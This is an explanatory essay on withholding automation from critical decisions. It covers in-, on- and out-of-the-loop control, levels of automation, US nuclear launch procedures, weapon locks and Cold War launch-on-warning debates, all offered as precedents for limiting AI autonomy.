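# Keeping critical decisions out of automatic hands: nuclear launch, weapons, aviation and the precedent for AI

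## What it means to withhold automation

To withhold automation is to leave a decision to a person even though a machine could make it. The best-known example is the decision to launch nuclear weapons. For decades the United States has had satellites and radars that can detect a missile attack and electronics that can fire missiles in response, but its missile crews still launch only on a person's order. In other fields, engineers have automated the decision. When the power or pressure in a nuclear reactor crosses a set limit, for example, a protection system shuts the reactor down without waiting for the operators.

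People who had thought hard about failure designed both arrangements, so neither "keep a human in charge" nor "let the machine handle it" works as a general rule. Governments and companies now argue about limits on what artificial intelligence (AI) systems may do without a person's approval and on how capable the systems may become. The older cases are the obvious place to look for precedents, but we need to define some terms to interpret them correctly.

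### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when a system needs that person's approval for each action, *on the loop* when the system acts by itself and the person can only stop it, and *out of the loop* when the person has no part once the system is on. The US Department of Defense gave the phrases their military meaning in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the department's 2012 definition puts a human in the loop when the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, operators on the loop can monitor a weapon and halt its attack. With the human out of the loop, a weapon can select and engage targets with no further human action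 once activated.

The practical difference is that an in-the-loop system stops if the person does nothing, while an on-the-loop system keeps running. Only the in-the-loop system has a *human decision point*, a step that cannot proceed until a person decides.

A weapon can have a human "on the loop" in name only. Human Rights Watch (2013), reviewing the US directive, counted some weapons with a human technically on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so thin that the human was in effect out of it. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) describes how the loop vocabulary has spread from weapons policy to technology companies, legal scholars and White House nuclear policy, and argues that the Department of Defense should aim for "meaningful human control" instead.

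### Ten levels of automation

Pilots and air traffic controllers have argued for years about keeping people in the loop. According to an article on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, staying in the loop is a matter of degree, and the debate is about which level of automation to use. The standard scale of levels goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how to divide the control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms between a distant operator and the onboard computer.

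The table below applies the later, better-known wording of the scale, from 2000, to an imaginary country whose satellites have just reported incoming missiles.

| Level | What the computer does | The launch decision at this level | The human is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Officers read the raw sensor data and draw up a response themselves | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Software lists every strike plan the country's forces could carry out | In the loop |
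| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software cuts the list to three plans | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software recommends one plan; if the leader agrees, officers carry it out | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The leader presses "approve" and software fires the missiles | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Software counts down four minutes and fires unless the leader cancels | On the loop |
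| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The missiles leave and the leader's screen reports it | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The leader finds out by sending a query | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it | The leader may or may not find out | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the human | The system fires and accepts no input from anyone | Out of the loop |

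The most important difference is between levels 5 and 6. If the leader is asleep, dead or cut off, a level 6 system launches the missiles and a level 5 system does not. The levels above 6 differ only in what the leader learns afterwards, which matters little with a ballistic missile because nobody can recall it. It would matter more in a slow process. If software dosed a city's water supply over several hours, a level 7 report after the first dose would leave the engineer time to stop the rest, so the engineer would be on the loop. The human's position therefore depends not only on the level but also on how fast the action runs and whether anyone can undo it.

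Speed alone does not move a system up the scale. *Launch on warning* means launching missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. It can happen at any of the first five levels, as long as a person gives the order, however hurriedly. *Automatic launch*, which sensors or software trigger with no human order at the time, begins at level 6. States adopted launch on warning by human order but withheld automatic launch, and a history that conflates the two will either miss that restraint or greatly overstate it.

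The scale has drawn considerable criticism, some of it from one of its inventors. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Sheridan's remark in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected, and a 2012 US Defense Science Board report that judged levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. Even the lowest level differs between versions. In *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the human does everything at the lowest levels until the computer carries out the decision, whereas in the 2000 wording the computer gives no help.

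Shneiderman's own, more basic objection is that automation and human control can increase together, which a single line from human control to computer control doesn't allow. He therefore plots them on separate axes. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because there is no time for anyone to intervene, and a reactor's shutdown system belongs in the same category. He also points to machines that stop people from acting, such as a car that will not start for a drunk driver, or train controls that prevent an engineer from taking a curve too fast. The ten levels have no place for these machines because the scale always gives the veto to the human. The scale is still useful for locating an existing decision point, but it is a poor guide to where one should be.

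### Four stages, and the dispute over the third

Several steps between a sensor reading and an explosion can be automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automatable functions into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing it. In plainer words, these are sensing, assessment, decision and execution, and each can be automated to a different degree.

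A reactor's shutdown system automates sensing, analysis, decision and execution. In a nuclear launch, these four stages are automated to different degrees. Satellites and radars do nearly all the sensing. Computers work out where the missiles came from and where they will land, while officers judge whether the reported attack is real. A person decides whether to launch, then people and machines carry out the order in turn until the missile is flying itself.

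Most disputes concern the third stage, decision, but some official promises cover other stages too. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which covers only the third stage. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in a joint paper of August 2022, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, which also covers assessment and execution. The Arms Control Association notes that states have no agreed definitions or guidelines for how AI tools might be used in nuclear operations, so it is unclear how far either promise binds anyone at the earlier stages.

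The earlier stages matter because they supply what the decision-maker sees. A leader who receives only the words "attack confirmed" and a recommended plan is in the loop by any definition, but has very little information on which to base a decision. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. One such change is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It produces errors of omission, where people fail to notice a problem because the machine missed it, and errors of commission, where they follow the machine against other evidence. According to *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, early training may reduce errors of commission among newcomers but is less likely to reduce errors of omission or to help experts.

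Under the same standard's rule of thumb for the decision stage, automation should do no more than suggest a preferred action when uncertainty and risk are high. That is level 4, one level below what "in the loop" permits. At level 5, the machine acts once one person approves, and no one else has to act.

### Two ways for a trigger to fail

Any trigger, human or mechanical, can act when it should not or fail to act when it should. Making a given sensor less likely to miss a real event generally makes it more likely to raise a false alarm. The FAA warns that designers who minimise misses at all costs will get frequent false alarms, and that users respond by ignoring them or turning them off.

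Rare events make this much worse. Let $b$ be the chance of a real attack on a given day, $h$ the chance that the system raises an alarm if there is one, and $f$ the chance that it raises an alarm on a quiet day. The chance that an alarm is true is then

$$p = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

A hypothetical warning system catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on any day is one in 10,000, $p$ is about 9%. About ten in eleven alarms are therefore false, even though the sensors are rarely wrong.

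Whether 9% is enough to act on depends on what each error costs. Write $F$ for the cost of acting wrongly and $M$ for the cost of failing to act. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$ and waiting has an expected cost of $pM$, so acting is the better bet when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a reactor's sensors had the same figures, an alarm would have a 9% chance of being real. A needless shutdown loses some electricity, while a missed emergency may lead to a meltdown. If the missed emergency is 1,000 times worse, the plant should shut down at any probability above about 0.1%, so 9% is far more than enough and no human needs to check the alarm first. For a nuclear launch, if responding to a false alarm is ten times worse than failing to respond to a true one, the threshold is 91%, and 9% is far too low. Something other than the sensors has to supply the missing confidence, and the case for a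 human decision point is that a person can bring in knowledge the sensors don't have.

The weak spot in this reasoning is $M$, because people disagree about its value and arithmetic will not settle the disagreement. A strategist who believes that an enemy's first strike could destroy the country's ability to retaliate will set $M$ very high, and will add that an enemy who expects a miss is more likely to attack. Someone who trusts submarines to survive and strike back later will set it much lower.

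Nuclear planners know the two errors as the *always/never dilemma*, a phrase the political scientist Scott Sagan credits to Peter Feaver in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Political leaders wanted weapons that would always work when ordered and never go off otherwise, which in Sagan's view was asking military commands for the impossible. They also wanted much tighter civilian control than for ordinary weapons. Each measure that helps with one demand tends to hurt another. For example, leaders can authorize subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, which planners call *predelegation*. This allows a launch if the leadership is killed, but it also increases the number of people who could launch by mistake. Giles David Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that states endanger strategic stability when they give lower-level commanders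 this ability early in a crisis. Predelegation still leaves the decision to a human, but one lower in the chain of command. An automatic trigger would remove that human decision, and it would best meet the "always" demand because it would work even if everyone in authority were dead.

### When a missing machine counts as restraint

Automation has been withheld from a decision if it was technically possible, someone proposed it, the people in charge deliberately declined it, and the refusal lasted. The absence of automation alone is weak evidence that anyone withheld it.

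Each condition excludes cases that only look like restraint. Nobody in 1946 withheld the launch decision from computers, because no computer could have made it. If nobody proposed automating a task, people may have kept doing it out of habit, so the case does not show how well a refusal would hold up against a determined advocate. A project that ran out of money does not count as a refusal either. A refusal that lasted three years may have been only a delay.

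Lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without manual human control, show why the third condition needs care. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (updated March 2026) describes them as not yet in widespread development. It also states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using them, so a US ban cannot be the reason they are scarce.

Refusals to automate also differ in what they restrict. An *autonomy cap* limits what a system may decide or do without human approval, however capable it is. Congress adopted one in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The provision does not limit the software's capability, so the Pentagon may make its warning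 systems as accurate as it can, but a person must still act to carry out those decisions.

A *capability cap* is a limit on what a system is able to do, or on building it at all. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, member states without nuclear weapons promised not to make or acquire them, regardless of who would give the launch order. To break that promise by building a bomb, a government has to enrich uranium or produce plutonium first. A government that breaks an autonomy cap may already own all the equipment and need only to change a procedure or some code.

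## How a nuclear launch order passes through human hands

Before the United States fires a missile in response to an attack, officers have to pass the warning to the president, and a command centre has to pass the president's order to the launch crews. These people and the sensors, communication links and procedures they rely on make up *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3).

The table below combines three accounts of the process. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, works through an imagined first strike on the United States. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) describes the launch protocol to propose changes to it. The Congressional Research Service explains the legal position.

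| Step | What machines do | What a person must do | If that person refuses or is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites sense the heat of a launch, radars track the missiles and software filters out clutter | Nothing | Detection continues |
| Assessment | Computers combine the tracks and predict where the missiles will land | Warning officers judge whether the attack is real | Officers in another command can still alert the president |
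| Conference | Secure links connect the participants | Officers set up the call and brief the president | The call goes ahead without the missing adviser |
| Choice | Almost nothing | The president picks a prepared plan, asks for a different one or declines | If the president declines, nothing launches; if the president is dead, authority passes to the successor |
| Authentication | Secure lines carry the president's code | The president gives a personal code and officers in the Pentagon war room check it | Without a matching code, the officers have no valid order to send |
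| Launch message | Radios and satellites carry the encrypted message by several routes | War room officers write and send it | An alternate command centre can send it |
| Launch | Electronics accept or reject the unlock code, then guide the missile | Crew members check the message against codes in a safe, unlock the weapons and fire them | Other crews can still launch |

Only the president can stop the whole launch by refusing. Planners added substitutes at every other step so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing a few people. As a result, a few people also cannot prevent a launch by refusing to take part.

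### Warning officers and the conference

The warning stage has relied on automation for decades. According to Hays, the missile-warning radars that the United States designed in the 1950s filtered their returns automatically because unaided operators could not do it. By the 1970s, infrared satellites could distinguish missile plumes from the background by their signature.

Warning officers at two air force bases, Petersen in Colorado and Offutt in Nebraska, then judge whether North America is under attack. They look for agreement between sensors that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and radar, so that a fault in one instrument is less likely to be mistaken for an attack. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) argues for leaving this judgement to people because software may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military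 context needed to tell whether the launch is a threat.

During the Cold War the United States kept warning and launching in separate organisations. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, assessed the attack, and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, would have carried out the response. Hays credits this separation with reducing the risk of an automatic or accidental launch. The separation seems to have weakened since. Blair reports that warnings now also reach the president through Strategic Command, the successor to the Strategic Air Command, whose officers try to start the process before anyone has confirmed an attack.

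The conference that follows is supposed to include the president's advisers, but Blair writes that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. Those who do join can only advise.

### Sole authority

The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, and according to NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, no statute limits the president's authority. Hays writes that the defence secretary shares this authority, but Blair calls the idea that the secretary has to confirm an order a popular misconception. He suggests that it comes from an old term, "national command authorities", which covered both the president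 and the secretary, and from a 1986 law that runs the chain of command through the secretary unless the president directs otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's account supports Blair. It also cites General Mark Milley, then the country's top military officer, who told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

The president authenticates the order with a code from a card that officials call the "biscuit". The code proves only who is speaking. US procedures check that officers carry out a presidential order properly, as *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations* points out, but few rules require anyone to certify that the order is justified.

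The Pentagon war room and its alternates hold the codes that release the weapons, and officers there put them into the launch message. The president does not have these codes, and so can authorise a launch but not carry one out. The officers have no authority to order a launch themselves, but they could send a message that looks valid. If the codes in the message match the ones in the crews' safes, Blair writes, the crews assume the order came from the president.

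In 2017 the head of Strategic Command and a former head said publicly that the military could refuse an illegal order to launch. Blair was not reassured, because the war room normally sends the order straight to the launch crews. A general at Strategic Command would receive it when they did, and any cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late. Strategic Command could withhold the order only if it was standing in for the war room. The generals' assurance also covered only illegal orders and not orders that were lawful but disastrous, and military lawyers have already vetted the prepared plans. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

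One remedy is to add another human decision point. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose that the defence secretary confirm that any order for first use came from the president, and that the attorney general certify that it is legal. Blair considers this one of the strongest proposals of its kind, partly because it would also protect against a hacker's forged order. He admits that Congress may lack the power to impose it on the executive branch. The proposal applies only to first use because even critics of sole authority accept that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to collect approvals.

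### How crews check an order and each other

Blair describes the launch message as shorter than a tweet. It contains the war plan, the starting time, an unlock code and an authentication code. Each crew has a safe holding *sealed authenticators*, which are codes the military distributed beforehand. The crew opens the safe and compares them with the authentication code in the message. If the codes differ, the crew does not launch.

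The *two-person rule* requires two authorised people to each confirm the order and act on it. Under a related practice, split knowledge, no one person has enough information to complete the critical steps alone.

Minuteman missile crews have a further check. The officers work in pairs in underground launch centres miles apart. When both officers in a centre turn their keys together, the centre casts one launch vote, and a launch normally needs votes from two centres, so at least four people have to act. Several centres can control the same missiles, so any two willing crews are enough, and one crew cannot stop a launch that two others have voted for. If the underground crews are all dead, officers can launch the missiles from an aircraft, which they practised with an unarmed Minuteman in April 2017.

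These arrangements let a crew judge whether an order is genuine but give it no formal say in whether the order is wise. Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, describes the response to an apparent attack as "a rote enactment of a prepared script". The crew still decides whether to turn its keys, but checklists and training exist to make that decision predictable. The president cannot recall a missile once the crew has fired it, but can call back bombers, which take hours to reach their targets.

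### Locks on the weapons

All of these rules depend on people following them. A *permissive action link* (PAL) guards against people who break them. It is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code.

The original worry was more about allies than rogue American officers. Around 1960 an inspection team visited NATO bases in Europe where foreign pilots sat in aircraft on alert, loaded with fully operational American nuclear weapons. At a German airfield the only visible sign of US control was an 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a nuclear weapons scientist on the tour, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

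President John F. Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to the NATO allies after reading a congressional report on the problem. In June 1962 he ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands. The order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), covered American as well as allied forces. A paper in the file for the order, *NSAM 160*, lists four aims, from the technically easiest to the hardest:

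- to stop a single deranged person from using a weapon
- to meet the legal and political requirements of US control
- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat
- to make a weapon useless to anyone who seizes it by force

The third aim shows that Washington was already thinking about its own commanders. The White House gave the project the highest national priority in March 1963, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*.

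The armed services resisted the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, the two sides of the always/never dilemma, and they cared more about readiness. The engineers had first called the devices "prescribed action links" and changed "prescribed" to "permissive" in the hope that it would sound less restrictive. The officers eventually accepted the locks because they allowed more freedom in a crisis. Locked weapons could be scattered widely, so that an enemy could not easily destroy or capture them, without the officers giving up control over their use.

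Fitting the locks still took decades. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many tactical nuclear weapons had no locks. Blair says bombers got them in 1970, silo missiles in 1977 and submarines in 1997. He has also said that before 1977 the unlock code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, and that confirming it was an item on the launch checklist. The Air Force told Congress that no one had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. Both statements could be true, since no crew has ever launched one in war.

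The earliest locks were three-digit combination locks, and later types took codes of six or twelve digits. Designers worried more about someone wiring around the lock than guessing the code, so they buried it deep inside the weapon. In the more advanced types, entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock permanently disables the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory. Such a lock is an example of *asymmetric automation*, in which a machine may stop something by itself but only a person may start it, in this case by sending a code. Hays points out that details of modern locks are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how well they work.

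### Human control without the president

Harry Truman gave the president control of nuclear decisions, and that system continues today, according to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020). His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, began to predelegate launch authority to senior commanders in case they came under attack and could not get a presidential decision in time. Blair writes that presidents from Eisenhower to Ronald Reagan predelegated authority extensively, and that the practice shrank at the end of the Cold War because it could compromise civilian control. For some three decades, then, senior commanders could have launched US nuclear weapons without a decision from the president, though humans would still have made every decision.

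Submarine crews could once have launched their missiles without any help from shore. The Navy went longest without locks because submarines ran little risk of capture, carried no foreign crew and could not count on receiving a code under water. The main safeguard was that a launch took several keys and the cooperation of most of the people on board. Since 1997, crews have also needed an unlock code from a command centre.

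Accounts differ on how a submarine crew would respond to an unexpected launch order. Blair says the crew would surface to confirm it, while Hays says submarines do not surface to receive orders because doing so would reveal their position. Both may be right, since confirming an order is different from receiving one.

People around a president can also resist orders informally. During the Watergate scandal, Schlesinger and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger reportedly told the Pentagon to check with them before carrying out any strange orders from Richard Nixon. Blair thinks this may have been prudent but calls it legally dubious, unreliable and a bad precedent.

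Each British prime minister gives the captains of the country's Trident missile submarines a "letter of last resort", with instructions to follow if all communications are lost. One person makes the decision in advance and another carries it out, perhaps after the first is dead. The letters let Britain prepare for the death of everyone in authority without an automatic trigger. Hays found no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

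Russia's leaders use portable command terminals, roughly equivalent to the American president's briefcase of war plans. By most accounts, the Russian president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have one. Outsiders do not know for certain whether a launch requires more than one of them to agree.

### What the current modernisation automates

The Pentagon is replacing much of the NC3 system. The Congressional Research Service reports that, by some estimates, NC3 consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Much of the old equipment is analogue, and replacing it with digital equipment makes it easier to add AI.

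Officials have been clearest about keeping humans in control of choosing and executing a launch order. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also repeated the 2022 promise of human control over the actions that inform and carry out the president's nuclear decisions, and specified that the human would be in the loop. According to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. In a June 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as intelligence analysis and planning, though they mentioned work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity.

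Most of the projects Agahi describes concern the warning stage. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to help the US Space Force reduce false missile tracks. In 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that human analysts might miss.

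These projects test how broadly Cotton's promise applies, because he included the actions that inform a decision. An officer can still judge a track that software has labelled "probably false", but if the software deletes the track, it has made the judgement without the officer knowing. Radar operators have relied on automatic filtering since the 1950s, so the problem is partly old. But the earlier filters did a narrower job, and a machine-learning system's reasons for rejecting a track can be much harder to inspect.

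The military certifies its main warning and nuclear communications satellites to make sure they work exactly as intended, even under attack. Hays warns that the military is now deploying large networks of smaller satellites that may feed data into NC3 without that certification. He asks how much weight officers should give this lower-quality data when a reading from the existing warning satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

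Communications software could also remove people from the process without anyone deciding to remove them. Proponents want AI to detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute messages faster than human operators could. Hays ranks this as a medium risk, below AI-directed launch, because the software might bypass an official who should have been part of the decision. He calls this a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority, in which the remaining participants would hold more power than intended.

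## Cold War proposals to launch automatically on warning

Each person in the launch sequence adds delay, and from the late 1950s American planners worried that there might not be enough time. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. The first American missile-warning radars, which began operating in the early 1960s, could give about fifteen minutes' notice. Missiles from submarines near the coast would arrive even sooner.

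American ICBMs stood in fixed silos. If Soviet missiles became accurate enough, a surprise attack could destroy most of the American missiles before the president ordered a launch. *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), a RAND Corporation study for the Air Force, described survivability as probably the most widely expressed concern about the missiles' future. The Pentagon could strengthen the silos, defend them, move the missiles around or rely on submarines instead. It could also fire the missiles before the Soviet warheads arrived, which required no new weapons.

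Launching on warning does not require removing the president from the decision. The argument for removing the president is about credibility. A threat to retaliate deters an enemy only if the enemy expects it to be carried out, and a president has good reasons not to do so. *‘Launch On Warning’* (Schaefer, 1981), an activist magazine article, cited the science writer Nigel Calder's point that a president might refuse to act, even on overwhelming electronic evidence, until warheads began exploding. Schaefer considered this hesitation wise but noted that it would defeat the purpose of launching on warning. A machine would not hesitate, which would make the threat more credible.

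### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, took this logic to its extreme in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device that could destroy all human life, protected from attack and connected through a computer to sensors across the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the country, the computer would set off the device, and nobody could stop it.

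Kahn thought a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable. He rated the doomsday machine very highly on most of these criteria and accepted that engineers could make an accident improbable, but he rejected it because nobody could control it. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill far too many people, with no chance for anyone to intervene.

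The earlier false-alarm calculation cannot account for this objection because it assumes that acting on a true alarm is better than ignoring it. With a doomsday machine, a true alarm also ends in the death of everyone, including the people the machine was supposed to protect, so better sensors would not have answered Kahn's objection. His machine also waited for actual explosions, which made it a proposal for automatic retaliation, not automatic launch on warning. Launch on warning would have to rely on much weaker evidence.

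Kahn meant the Doomsday Machine as a thought experiment. He wrote that he had once hesitated to discuss it in case some colonel drew up an official requirement for one, but that almost everyone rejected the idea, apart from some scientists and engineers who cared only about maximising deterrence. Given that rejection, he asked how many lives it would be acceptable to risk to prevent a surprise attack, if it was unacceptable to risk them all. Ordinary nuclear threats also put millions of people at risk.

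### What the declassified record contains

The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified government papers, summarised 34 documents on launch on warning from 1958 to the early 1980s. The officials in these summaries argue about whether a president should order a launch based on sensor data. None of them proposes a launch without a human order.

| Date | Source | Position on launch on warning | Does anyone discuss a launch with no human order? |
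|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | National Security Council planning paper | Avoid launching missiles on a warning alone | No |
| Early 1960s | Robert McNamara, defence secretary | Never, while he held office | No |
| 1968 | Strategic Air Command history | Best military answer, but politically unacceptable | No, though planners wanted faster presidential procedures |
| 1969 | White House briefing paper | Dangerous because of false reports | No |
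| 1970 | US-Soviet arms talks | Very dangerous, according to the chief American negotiator | Perhaps: he asked about firing "solely" on sensor readings |
| 1970 | Paul Nitze, arms negotiator | Dangerous, but perhaps unavoidable | No |
| 1970 | Harold Brown, arms negotiator | Useful to be able to do it | No |
| 1975 | National Security Council meeting | Participants disagreed | Indirectly: Henry Kissinger said safeguards could prevent it |
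| 1978 | Pentagon study | Helps deterrence, but no substitute for a better missile force | No, though analysts considered a stand-in for the president |
| 1979 | William Odom, White House official | Take it out of the war plan | No |
| 1981 | President Reagan's directive NSDD-13 | Keep Moscow guessing, but do not rely on it irrevocably | No |

The 1960 paper came from the council's Planning Board, which worried that missiles, unlike bombers, could not be recalled. The board doubted that the new radars or their successors could ever provide enough confidence to launch missiles. According to Burr's *Launch on Warning* (2001), an earlier edition of the collection, the board preferred a reliable "bomb alarm" that would report actual nuclear explosions. The president would then know that the attack was real, but some missiles would already have been lost.

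McNamara apparently objected even more strongly. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the development of Air Force weapons, wanted a satellite system called MIDAS to detect missile launches and argued that it would make launch on warning possible. A witness later recalled that McNamara was furious and told Schriever that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack.

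This account rests on one person's memory. In November 1961 McNamara had assured a senator that fifteen minutes was long enough to assess a warning, consult the president and launch part of the missile force. He did reject MIDAS in 1962, but his reasons were that it was expensive, duplicated other systems and mattered less once the silos were stronger. If the witness was right, McNamara went well beyond refusing automation and ruled out launching on warning even on the president's personal order, a policy his successors did not keep.

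By 1968 the Strategic Air Command was worried that Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from launching. Its planners concluded that firing on warning was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable". The Archive suggests this was probably because it reduced presidential control. The planners hoped that better sensors and "streamlined" procedures for the country's leaders would make the idea more acceptable, and they expected to have to change safety rules and crew checklists. They wanted to speed up every human step but did not propose removing any.

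### False reports

In 1969 the argument reached Congress, where opponents of a proposed missile defence system, including Senator Albert Gore Sr., suggested launching on warning as another way to save the ICBMs. Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, prepared a briefing to help Kissinger, the national security adviser, reject the suggestion as "dangerous and irresponsible". Lynn noted that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. He also included the strongest evidence for launching on warning, that a new satellite might produce only one false alarm a year.

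Even so, if the chance of a Soviet attack was 1% a year and the satellite detected every attack, there would be about 100 false alarms for every real one, so it would be irresponsible to launch missiles automatically on its warnings.

Analysts at the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas thought a second sensor would solve the problem, because the chance of matching false alarms from two systems that measured different things was "infinitesimal". This is true only if the two systems fail independently. A fault in the computers that receive both signals can produce false warnings that appear to come from both systems, as an exercise program did at the NORAD warning centre in November 1979.

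The same analysts found that time was short even with satellites, which could give nearly 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet ICBM attack. They allowed eleven minutes for launch crews to receive, check and carry out the order, and another four to decode and transmit messages. That left less than fifteen minutes for everything before that. Blair, the former launch officer, countered that the launch would take three minutes at most. The dispute shows how much time planners could gain by speeding up people's work before they had any reason to automate the president's decision.

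### Keeping Moscow guessing

At the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in April 1970, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, remarked that new warning systems would let governments launch their silo-based missiles before an enemy's strike landed. A few weeks later his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, asked whether governments should plan to fire "solely" on possibly fallible signals, and called such a posture very dangerous. Smith could have meant a computer launching the missiles or a president deciding to launch based only on a computer's report. The discussion did not go much further. The senior Soviet officer present, General Ogarkov, told an American general that as a military man he ought to know the answer to Smith's question. Smith later quoted the US defence secretary, who had expressed only a "hope" that no administration would adopt the strategy.

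Smith had noticed that Soviet uncertainty about American plans might have some deterrent value, but he thought the danger outweighed it. Others disagreed. Brown, a former Air Force secretary on Smith's delegation, told Kissinger that an ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make a Soviet attack on the silos risky and unattractive, though he did not necessarily want a doctrine of launching on warning. K. Wayne Smith, a National Security Council official, objected that the capability might lead one side or the other to act rashly in a crisis.

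Nitze, a veteran Cold War official on the same delegation, thought that launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis. But he feared that the United States might have to adopt the policy if its silos became vulnerable enough, unless it built a first-strike capability or moved all its missiles to sea.

At the 1975 council meeting Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, called launch on warning accident-prone. Kissinger defended it, replying that the command system could ensure that no missile was launched without presidential authority. This is the clearest statement in the collection that a launch should still require the president's order. Brent Scowcroft, who had succeeded Kissinger as national security adviser, added that it did no harm if the Soviets thought the Americans irrational.

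RAND's analysts had reached a similar position that year. According to the National Security Archive, Builder and colleagues wanted the ability to launch during an attack for its deterrent value but advised against declaring it as policy. They also doubted that saving the ICBMs was important enough to justify relying on a decision to launch during an attack. The Air Force later planned a public demonstration in which it would launch a Minuteman from California in response to a satellite warning. Deputy defence secretary Robert Ellsworth cancelled it, perhaps because it was too controversial.

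Kahn's machine was supposed to deter by making retaliation certain. These officials relied instead on uncertainty, since a Soviet planner only had to believe that the president might launch on warning. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes the president is alive and can be reached.

The physicist Richard Garwin publicly argued for launching under attack. According to Schaefer, he argued that missiles reserved for this purpose would not be aimed at Soviet silos, so they would not enable the United States to strike first. Garwin admitted that even elaborate safeguards would leave some risk of error, but he thought the risk worth taking. Iklé continued to oppose the idea, and in 1980 he warned in the *Washington Post* about the growing risk of accidental war.

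### The option that entered the war plan

In 1978 Pentagon analysts studied *launch under attack*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the same way as launch on warning. They found that the United States could probably do it and that the possibility might deter the Soviets, but they did not think it could replace a better missile force. Because communications with the president might fail, they concluded that the system would need a way to transfer authority quickly to a well-briefed survivor. They wrote that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

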